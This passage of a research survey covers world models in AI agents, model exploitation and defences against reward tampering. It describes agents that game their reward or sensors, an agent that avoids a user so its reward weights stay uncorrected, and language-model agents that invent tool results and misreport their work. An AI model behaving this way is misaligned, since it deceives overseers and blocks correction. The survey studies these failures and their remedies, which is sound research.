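The method infers a probability from the agent's bets. Suppose that when the recycling robot searches for cans on a low battery, it runs the battery flat with probability 0.3. An experimenter tells the robot to make 20 such searches, but first to take an action that bets either that at most $k$ searches will run the battery flat or that more than $k$ will. The robot achieves its goal only if it bets correctly. A robot that always makes the better bet will choose "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 5, and "at most $k$" from 6 onwards. The experimenter divides the switching point by the number of searches and gets $6/20 = 0.3$, although the robot never stated a probability.

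This goal has a depth of 41, because each of the 20 searches counts as two sub-goals and the opening bet as one. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 0.11 of the truth, or within 0.034 with 200 searches. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the same robot with 200 searches could be off by 0.0024, more than twice that probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and know almost nothing about accidents that happen once in a thousand tries. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover even a rough model from the policy of an agent that only has to bring about the right next state.

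They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on records of random behaviour. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. But the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy carries information about how the world works. Richens and colleagues accept that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also relies on an experimenter who states each goal and compares the agent's responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told their goals and must rely only on their own history, and points out that any knowledge these agents have of the world must be in their memory.

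### Goals about hidden states and goals about observations

If an agent observes the whole state, knowing how the world works and knowing how its inputs behave amount to the same thing. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped this assumption and also allowed the agent to act at random. For an agent with a failure rate $\delta$ below one half that can handle goals with $N$ attempts, the error is at most

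$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \quad\text{where}\quad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the recycling robot with a failure rate of 0.1, this guarantees an estimate within 0.21 after 20 searches and within 0.05 after 200. The guarantee is weaker than before, but the error bound still shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows.

The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can act at random until it happens to have made all 20 searches. Its only choice that matters is the opening bet, and it can't bet well on every such goal without knowing the probability. It may achieve a goal without ever finding out. Since its observations never change, it could not have learned the probability by watching, and the theorem does not explain how else it could have learned it.

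All this depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world that produces those observations. For instance, if only one observation is possible, the agent doesn't need to know anything about the world. For less extreme cases, Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the world an optimal agent must know.

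Suppose a lid covers the plate in the apricot example. To achieve goals about the apricot, an agent needs to know how likely the apricot is to roll off the plate under the lid. An agent that has to produce certain camera images doesn't need to know this while the lid stays on, because the camera shows the lid wherever the apricot is.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) argues that success in a partly hidden environment does not by itself reveal how the hidden states change. The apparent conflict with Cifuentes arises because Nayebi's goals are bets on future observations, like the tests that Littman and colleagues used to represent state. Such bets cannot distinguish between hidden worlds that produce the same observations.

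These bets force an agent to have a memory. Suppose a robot's camera shows the same image of a cereal box after two different histories. In one, the robot saw someone put a cup behind the box, and it would have a 90% chance of seeing a cup if it drove around the box. In the other, it saw someone take the cup away, and the chance is 10%. A robot that remembers what happened can win its bet 90% of the time in either case. A robot that treats the two histories alike has to bet the same way in both, so it wins 50% of the time on average, which is 44% below the best possible rate. Nayebi proves a general version of this result for any two histories that call for confident but opposite bets.

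An even bet shows only whether the robot acts as if the cup is more likely to be there than not. An experimenter can recover the probability the robot assigns by letting it choose between the bet and a series of lotteries with known odds. That probability is still a prediction about what the camera will show.

Designers usually want an agent to achieve goals about hidden states, but training can score only what a sensor or observer reports. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a well-trained agent has learned about unmeasured parts of the world.

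### How small errors grow

A world model can be nearly right about every step and badly wrong about where a long plan leads. Sailors and robots that navigate by dead reckoning estimate their position from their speed, heading and time travelled, without looking at landmarks. Suppose a robot's heading is off by 1° and it drives 100 metres. It ends up

$$100 \times \sin 1^\circ \approx 1.75 \text{ metres}$$

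to one side of where it believes it is, which is enough to miss a doorway. After 200 metres, it is 3.5 metres off. The error grows faster if the heading itself drifts. A robot whose heading drifts by 0.01° per metre is about 0.9 metres off course after 100 metres and 3.5 metres off after 200, so doubling the distance quadruples the error.

Checking the world stops the error from growing. If the robot with the 1° error corrects its position from a landmark every 10 metres, it is never more than about 0.17 metres off, however far it drives, even without a better compass. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats such correction as a requirement for competent behaviour because the true state is usually hidden, so an agent needs a belief about it and a way to update that belief as observations arrive.

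A standard result, which researchers call the simulation lemma, gives the corresponding limit for plans in general. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's one-step error, the most by which it can misjudge the probability that the next state falls in any given set. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the model is right about the reward for each state and action. Now imagine running the model and the world side by side under the same policy. At each step, they part ways with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so they have parted by step $t$ with a probability of at most $t\varepsilon$. The expected reward at step $t$ can therefore differ by at most $t\varepsilon$. Over a plan of $H$ steps, the model's estimate $\hat{V}$ of the total reward and the true value $V$ satisfy

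$$\lvert \hat{V} - V \rvert \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With a one-step error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimated total reward for a 10-step plan can be off by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. For a 100-step plan, it can be off by up to 49.5 out of 100, so the model may be almost useless for judging the plan. If a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, the error is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

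These are worst cases. Many errors cancel out, and some surroundings correct them, as when corridor walls keep a robot from straying. But the lemma also requires the one-step error to be small in every situation the plan leads to. A learned model is usually accurate only in situations like those in its training data, and an agent that searches for the best plan may well choose one that leads outside those situations.

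### The agent that won inside its own model

When an agent searches for the best plan, it tends to find plans that score well only because its model is wrong. Choosing such plans is called model exploitation. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are all worth exactly 0.5, and its model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.65. If the agent compares 1,000 such plans, the highest estimate will average about 0.82, but the chosen plan will still be worth 0.5.

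Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, saw this happen in an agent they trained entirely inside a learned simulation of a video game. In the game, a VizDoom level, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of more than 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the level.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and a memory network predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. After training on 10,000 episodes of random play, these two networks could together simulate the game. The third part, a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers, chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied those numbers and favoured the versions that survived longest in the simulation.

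In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The memory network modelled the rules only approximately and didn't keep the number of monsters right. The controller could also use the memory network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that the complexity of a learned simulation gives an agent more to exploit, because the agent is optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

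To make exploitation harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the simulation. A setting they call the temperature controls how widely the memory network's predictions vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
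| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 in the game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the simulation did slightly worse than random in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the game, and the controller scored better in the game than it had in training. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less, although its results varied much less between attempts.

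The collapse at a temperature of 0.10 has a simpler cause than the vanishing fireballs. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. Almost any controller gets a perfect score, so the evolutionary algorithm does not select for dodging. Unlike the controller that extinguished fireballs, this one did not have to discover a flaw in the model. Scores in the simulation would not have revealed either failure, and only tests in the real game showed which temperature worked best.

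An agent that exploits its model can learn from its next observations that something is wrong, provided that it survives and its designers let it learn from them. For example, a controller that expects the fireballs to vanish sees them coming and gets hit. Input tampering differs because the agent keeps seeing what it aimed to see, as when a robot holds a photograph up to its camera.

### Remedies, and agents that learn in imagination

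Besides adding noise, designers can make an agent distrust predictions about unfamiliar situations. A common method trains several models on the same data and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree. If $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward and $u$ measures the disagreement, the agent plans with

$$\tilde{r} = \hat{r} - \lambda u,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted reward of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.05, while a strange one has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the familiar plan wins by 0.55 to 0.5. The penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they learned from the same data. If nobody ever recorded a fireball in one corner of the room, all the models may agree that the corner is safe. Ha and Schmidhuber likewise observe that models which estimate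 their own uncertainty reduce the problem without fully solving it.

Another remedy is to keep imagined plans short. The agent starts from a situation it has observed, imagines a few steps, and then starts again from another observed situation. With a one-step error of 0.01, a single imagined run of 100 steps can misjudge the total reward by up to 49.5, while ten runs of ten steps can misjudge it by at most 4.5 in total. But a short run leaves out whatever happens later, so the agent has to rely on a learned estimate of how good its final situation is, and that estimate can be wrong too.

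New observations can correct the model's errors. In the Dyna design, which Sutton introduced in 1990, an agent acts in the world, improves its model with what it observes, plans with the model, and acts again. Ha and Schmidhuber propose a similar loop for harder tasks than those they tried. If the controller learns a trick that works only in the simulation, it will try the trick in the real game, and the record of its failure becomes training data for the model. They also suggest adding a curiosity reward, like the one in the maze with the television. The agent would then treat uncertainty as a reason for an action while collecting data, and as a reason against it while carrying out a task. However, the agent has to try out bad plans for real, which is harmless in a video game but may be unacceptable for a car.

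Dreamer 4, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, trained without collecting any new observations. It learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model. It was then tested on mining diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, but no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone.

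Several differences help explain why Dreamer 4 did not fail like the controller that acted as if fireballs would vanish. Its recordings came from people trying to make progress in the game, so they covered many of the situations a good player meets, while Ha and Schmidhuber's came from random play. Dreamer 4 also learned to imitate the recorded players before it practised in imagination, and its later training discouraged it from straying far from their behaviour, much as a penalty for unfamiliar situations would.

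Dreamer 4 learned in imagination, but it chose each action in the real game in response to what was on the screen, so an error in one prediction did not carry over into later ones. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did the same, and its best controller beat the top score of 820 on the level's public leaderboard. Agents can therefore learn successfully in imagination if the model is accurate where they need it, but when they act for long stretches without observing the world, nothing corrects the model's errors.

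### Language models that reason instead of looking

A language-model agent usually has no separate simulator, but it can write out what it expects to happen and then continue as if it had happened. Its predictions and the results it gets from the world both appear as text in the same history, which makes them easy to confuse.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in agents that fix bugs in real software projects. Such an agent can read files, edit them and run tests, so it can check its ideas at almost any time. They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, and describe three forms of it:

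- The agent keeps making more elaborate plans and hardly carries any of them out.
- After an error, it issues a chain of actions in one step, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
- It ends the task because it predicts that its solution works, or that no solution will, without testing the prediction.

An agent that carries out a chain of actions without checking the results is like a robot navigating by dead reckoning. If its first edit to a file fails, every later edit starts from a file that doesn't contain what the agent thinks it does.

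To measure overthinking, Cuadron and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the records of 3,908 attempts by 19 models and score each attempt from 0 to 10. They did not tell it whether the attempts had succeeded. Its scores closely matched those of four experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5, and the others 2.2. Each additional score point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among the reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

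OpenAI's o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.4 when set to reason a lot and 2.8 when set to reason less, so long reasoning was not itself the problem. The difference is small beside the variation between attempts. How the model requested actions mattered much more. With native function calling, a model sends each action as a structured request that the surrounding program carries out. When o1 used this instead of writing its actions as ordinary text, its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole rise, since o1 improved only from 36% to 41% with it on another benchmark.

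Overthinking and failure may also cause each other. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models overthink more because they struggle to understand their environment and fall back on their own reasoning. Comparing attempts by the same model partly avoids this problem. At low reasoning effort, o1 solved 21.0% of the problems with a single attempt at each, and 27.3% when Cuadron and colleagues took two attempts and kept the one with the lower overthinking score. The score helps to identify the better attempt, although it may reflect signs that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause.

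### Results that no tool returned

An agent can go further and report an observation it never made. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on tasks such as looking up the weather or booking an appointment. The tools were simulated, so a program could work out what each one should have returned. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result without having used any tool. These figures are minimums, because the rule for detecting such reports missed about a third of the cases a language-model judge flagged.

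Most of these reports arose because the program that ran the agents let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, then accepted the answer without carrying out the request. Among the commercial models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call. The models had filled in the result they expected instead of waiting for the real one. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, used tools in 61% of runs under this program and in 93.5% when it could use native function calling, so the rates depend on both the model and its software. In a separate trial, four OpenAI models invented results about as often with real tools (11.6%) as with simulated ones (13.8%), so simulating the tools did not cause the problem.

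Invented results can easily escape notice. On one set of 306 runs, a simple comparison with reference texts marked 63.4% of the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as correct. Gurram's program, which checked whether the agent had used the right tools and reported what they returned, accepted only 5.6%. The reference texts described the tasks but did not contain the answers, so a made-up temperature for Mumbai could pass if the answer mentioned Mumbai. A model trained with such a comparison as its reward would get the same reward for inventing a result as for looking one up.

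Gurram also measured what happens when an agent receives a real result for the wrong request. After the agent wrote its first request, a program secretly changed one detail, for example from London to Manchester. The agent then got the result for the wrong city and could recover only by noticing and asking again. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. Where the altered request ran without an error message, the share was 71.0%, against 26.3% in the matching runs without the change. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, 157 ended without the agent repeating the request correctly. A single early error could reach the final answer because nothing in the agent's procedure made it compare the result with the question.

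Later experiments show that the way a tool fails affects whether an agent admits the failure or gives a false answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), four models worked through 2,100 runs in which a tool failed. They confidently gave a specific wrong answer in 6% to 26% of the runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4 did this least often. When a tool refused access because the agent lacked permission, the agents admitted failure in 78.1% of the runs. They were much more likely to give a false answer when the tool returned part of what they needed. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, \$32,000, as the total for the whole table, which was actually \$48,750.

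This agent added up real numbers and wrongly assumed they were complete, whereas Gurram's agent invented things. The remedy is similar, since counting the rows would have exposed the gap. An agent that checks only after an error message will miss many faults. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests eight kinds of failure, and in six of them the tool reports success.

Simple automatic checks do not reliably catch these errors either. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld 186 answers to tasks that the validating program could check. The model had got 100 of those tasks wrong in a run without the monitor, fewer than the 130 wrong answers expected if 186 had been withheld at random. The check on numbers did especially badly, partly because it counted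 list numbering and parts of dates as invented data. It also could not have caught the \$32,000 total by checking the table's rows one at a time, because every number in the sum was real.

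## Designs that direct an agent at the world instead of its inputs

An agent that checks its predictions can find out that the plate is empty, but if its goal concerns the camera image, it may still hold a photograph of a full plate up to the lens. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by defining the agent's goal in terms of what it believes about the world. Others have tried to design its training so that it gains nothing by tampering with its inputs.

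### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent compute its utility in two steps. It first looks for the program that best explains its history $h$. To do this, it weighs how probable each program $q'$ makes the history against the program's prior probability $\rho(q')$, which is higher for shorter programs:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q').$$

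This program is the agent's world model. Its hidden states are latent variables, such as whether there is an apricot on the plate. The agent then averages utility over every sequence $z$ of hidden states that the program may have passed through:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Suppose the utility is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the agent's probability that an apricot is there. Putting a real apricot on the plate might raise that probability to 0.98. Holding a photograph of one up to the camera produces the same image, but the agent's history also records that it lifted the photograph to the lens. The photograph explains the image, so the probability of an apricot stays near zero. This works only because the history contains actions as well as observations. Hibbard similarly points out that without the actions, the agent could not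 allow for the ways it can blind itself.

One of Hibbard's examples shows what the agent would lose by blinding itself. The environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent guesses the next value and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can also switch on a delusion box, Ring and Orseau's device for overwriting observations. If the agent watches the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is

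$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875.$$

If the agent keeps the box on, it never sees the variable, so it scores 0.5 on average. An agent whose utility depended on matching its observation would keep the box on, because it could set the box to show whatever it had guessed and score 1 every time.

The example shows that the agent has no reason to leave the box on, but the agent might still use it sometimes. It needs to look only once in each cycle, just after the value may have changed, and could use the box on the other steps without losing anything. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations. A second example adds some unpredictability by giving a repeating pattern a 1% chance of breaking at each step. The utility in that example depends on a variable that the agent never observes and has to infer from two others,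 which shows that an agent's goal can concern something its sensors don't measure.

Hibbard offers these examples as demonstrations, not as a proof about a broad class of agents. The main difficulty is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only describe what they care about, for instance by giving a person's name, address and photograph, and rely on an algorithm to find the matching part of the model. Hibbard assumes that such an algorithm exists, but it may find nothing or pick the wrong variable. If it matches the description "apricot" to a variable for round orange things in front of the camera, the agent can again satisfy its goal with a picture.

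The model can also be wrong. Hibbard (2013) argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself. Hibbard's example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Designers who cannot write down a utility function might let the agent learn one. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. In their example, a judge watches a chess game and reports the true utility of the position, but the agent may have altered the sensor that carries the report.

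Treating reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its sensor. Suppose the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function $u_1$, under which losing is worth −1, and probability 1/3 to $u_2$, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent lost on purpose and rigged its sensor to report a reward of 1, that reward would fit only $u_2$, so the agent would become certain of $u_2$ and value its loss at 1. It foresees this and chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always ranks its actions as a reward-maximising agent would.

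Their remedy compares two of the agent's own predictions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering. Let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability, given its beliefs about the utility function, that the state is really worth $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor fixed, $B(1 \mid s) = 1$ but $C(1 \mid s) = 1/3$, so the rule forbids that plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, and its value is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The agent prefers the neutral position. More generally, the observed reward drops out of the value of every permitted action, which becomes

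$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The agent can still learn from its rewards, but it cannot choose in advance what it will learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking the fridge for milk, where you learn whether there is any by looking inside, not by deciding to look.

The rule is attractive because designers don't have to list the ways of tampering, but they do need beliefs $C$ that agree with $B$ whenever the sensor is accurate. In a toy model with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, Everitt and Hutter recovered these beliefs from two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. An ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent could usually choose only states with an accurate sensor. However, the theory covers only one action and one reward.

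A deeper problem is that one candidate utility function values a state by whatever the sensor reports there, like the proximal hypothesis in Cohen's argument, and so directly assigns high value to tampering. Everitt and Hutter can exclude it by allowing only utility functions that don't depend on the sensor's state, but then someone has to know which parts of the agent's internal representation describe the sensor. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues note in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the design leaves open how to represent the state of the world and which utility functions to consider plausible at the start.

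### Rocks, diamonds and causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to compare remedies. A diagram has a node for each of the agent's decisions, each reward and each other relevant variable. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

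An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and would get more reward as a result. It can have such a goal only for things that lie on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of its decisions to a reward. If no such path runs through the camera, the agent gains nothing by interfering with it. A path isn't enough to establish that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

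Such a proof is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If the person drawing it overlooks a route from the agent's arm to the camera, the proof gives false reassurance. The method also assumes that the agent maximises the rewards in the diagram, an assumption that Turner questions for trained systems.

The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In one version, two tiles on the grid store the weights of the reward function:

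$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

At first, the weights wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. When the agent comes by, a user on the grid corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also switch a weight between −1 and +1 by stepping on that weight's tile. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, one path runs from the agent's action through the weights to the reward.

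### Judging plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent should evaluate its imagined future with the reward function it has now. At step $k$ the agent then maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the environment state and $m$ is the last step. Changing the weights later earns no credit under the current weights, so the agent has no reason to inflate them.

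This can give the agent a reason to preserve its present weights, if it foresees that its later choices will follow whatever weights it has then. On the grid, it avoids the user, who would correct the weights, and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider an agent that plans as if its current weights would govern all its later choices, even though they may not. Under that assumption, it cannot affect the rewards it counts by changing its future weights, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles. The user corrects the weights, and the agent gathers diamonds.

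The result depends on the reward function being private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that is indifferent to its future reward function also will not protect it from accidents.

Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal, much as Everitt and Hutter's agent treats rewards. On the grid, an agent with this design visits the user as soon as it can. Its only reason to influence the corrections is to make them more informative, but that could include interrogating the user by force. The designers also have to specify how the corrections relate to the goal, and a specification that does not account for tampered data will mislead the agent.

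*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by current values into a training method. The agent keeps a learned model of its reward. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the training program trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If each score is within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's true performance, the copy that learned from an accepted experience can be worse than the other by at most $2\varepsilon$.

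They tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each task. Two of the robots had simulated sensor faults:

- A four-legged robot received a bonus of ten times its contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 while it ran faster than 3.5. This imitates hard landings that overload a motion sensor, so that the robot seems to move faster than it does.
- A two-legged runner received a bonus when its front tip dropped below −0.23 at a speed above 6, with one point for each millimetre below zero. This imitates a downward-facing optical sensor that overestimates speed when it is too close to the ground.

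The third robot, an arm, could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps. Ordinary learners exploited these flaws. The new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although its average for the two-legged runner was slightly lower. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which did nearly as well. They froze the reward model after early training and ignored all later rewards, and the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including both sensor faults. The sensor tests are therefore good evidence that a reward model learned before a fault appears can protect an agent from it, but they provide little evidence about whether comparing the two copies adds anything.

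The comparison did matter in a gridworld where the agent loses points for crossing a square on the shortest path, but only while a supervisor is present. With a frozen reward model and no comparison, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

The method needs early experience in which the agent has not yet exploited any flaws. The robots got this experience by moving randomly, which rarely triggers the flaws. For the gridworlds, the researchers had to build versions without the exploit. In the one task where they varied the amount of early training, 300 steps were enough for every run, and without any, the method did no better than an ordinary learner.

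Tomato Watering is the task most like the photograph at the lens, because a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked on this task only when the researchers gave the scoring program a model that tracked the real tomatoes, so they had to supply the link between observations and the world by hand.

### Rewards that depend on the history or on beliefs

Tomato Watering shows that protecting the reward function is not enough, because the function can stay exactly as the designers wrote it and still receive false input. Everitt and colleagues add this problem to their grid by letting the agent see only four tiles at a time. The agent can visit special tiles that add fake rocks or diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its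 view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history, which includes any visit to the tile that adds fake diamonds. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there must be a reward function that rewards only agents that have followed that policy so far. On the grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right and then standing still.

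Such a function has no practical use, since the designers could have programmed those steps directly. They want a function that identifies success even by routes nobody planned, so it must determine from the record whether the agent has tampered. The remedy also fails if the agent can rewrite the reward function, because the old function cannot penalise anything once it has been replaced. Designers would therefore also have to protect the function from being rewritten.

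The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, computes reward from the agent's beliefs. The agent then gets no reward for diamonds it knows are fake. It has no reason to corrupt its own world model only if it plans as if its current model would govern its later choices and the model is private. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Training that changes how the model encodes beliefs could cause the same misinterpretation without tampering.

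Above all, the agent must have beliefs about the right things. On the grid, adding a fifth fake object clears all the fakes from the camera. The real diamonds may then come back into view, so keeping track of them helps a model predict observations. If the fakes were permanent, the real diamonds would never again affect what the agent sees, and training a model only on prediction would give it no incentive to represent them.

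### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a situation is only by being in it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot gets this reading every time it enters the shower, and nothing it experiences elsewhere can show that the reading is wrong.

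Without further assumptions, the robot cannot do much better than this. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the sensor errors change so that every observation stays the same. The robot behaves identically in both worlds, so its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at each step. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues use this to prove that in the worst case, every policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

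Their solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, a person might carefully evaluate a situation that the agent is not in. Suppose the agent knows that at most one of two states distorts feedback. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either observation could be false, so the true rewards might be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent can receive reports about both states from each of them. If every report gives 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to distort feedback. In general, if at most $q$ states distort feedback, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a single state that it knows to be safe, or by majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ different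 states.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to neural networks. At each step the agent takes one action, $a$, and asks a supervisor about another, $k$, which it draws independently from the same policy. The supervisor's approval should reflect the long-term consequences of $k$. The training program adjusts the policy using only the approval for $k$.

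The method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the question. Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or to tamper, the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the feedback. If the agent always asks about the action it is taking, it observes 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so training favours tampering. If it asks about an independent action, it tampers during half of its questions of either kind. The average answer is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, and working keeps its lead of 1. The same holds for the policy-gradient update. If $c$ is the distortion, its average contribution is

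$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = 0,$$

because $k$ is independent of $a$ and the second factor is always zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change it by pushing the blocks. The task was to collect small apples and then unlock a door to a large one. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

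| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, approval of an independent action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

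Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval alone. Agents trained on approval look only one step ahead, so they pushed blocks they happened to pass but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed more than half of the remaining tampering. The lowest rate, 6%, equals that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks, which suggests that the tampering still left was mostly accidental.

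The approval in these tests came from a network trained with access to the true reward. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling can protect good feedback, but it did not test whether people can judge the long-term effects of single actions well enough to give such feedback. The assumption about distortion would also fail if an agent persuaded its supervisor to like one particular action, since that tampering would change some answers more than others.

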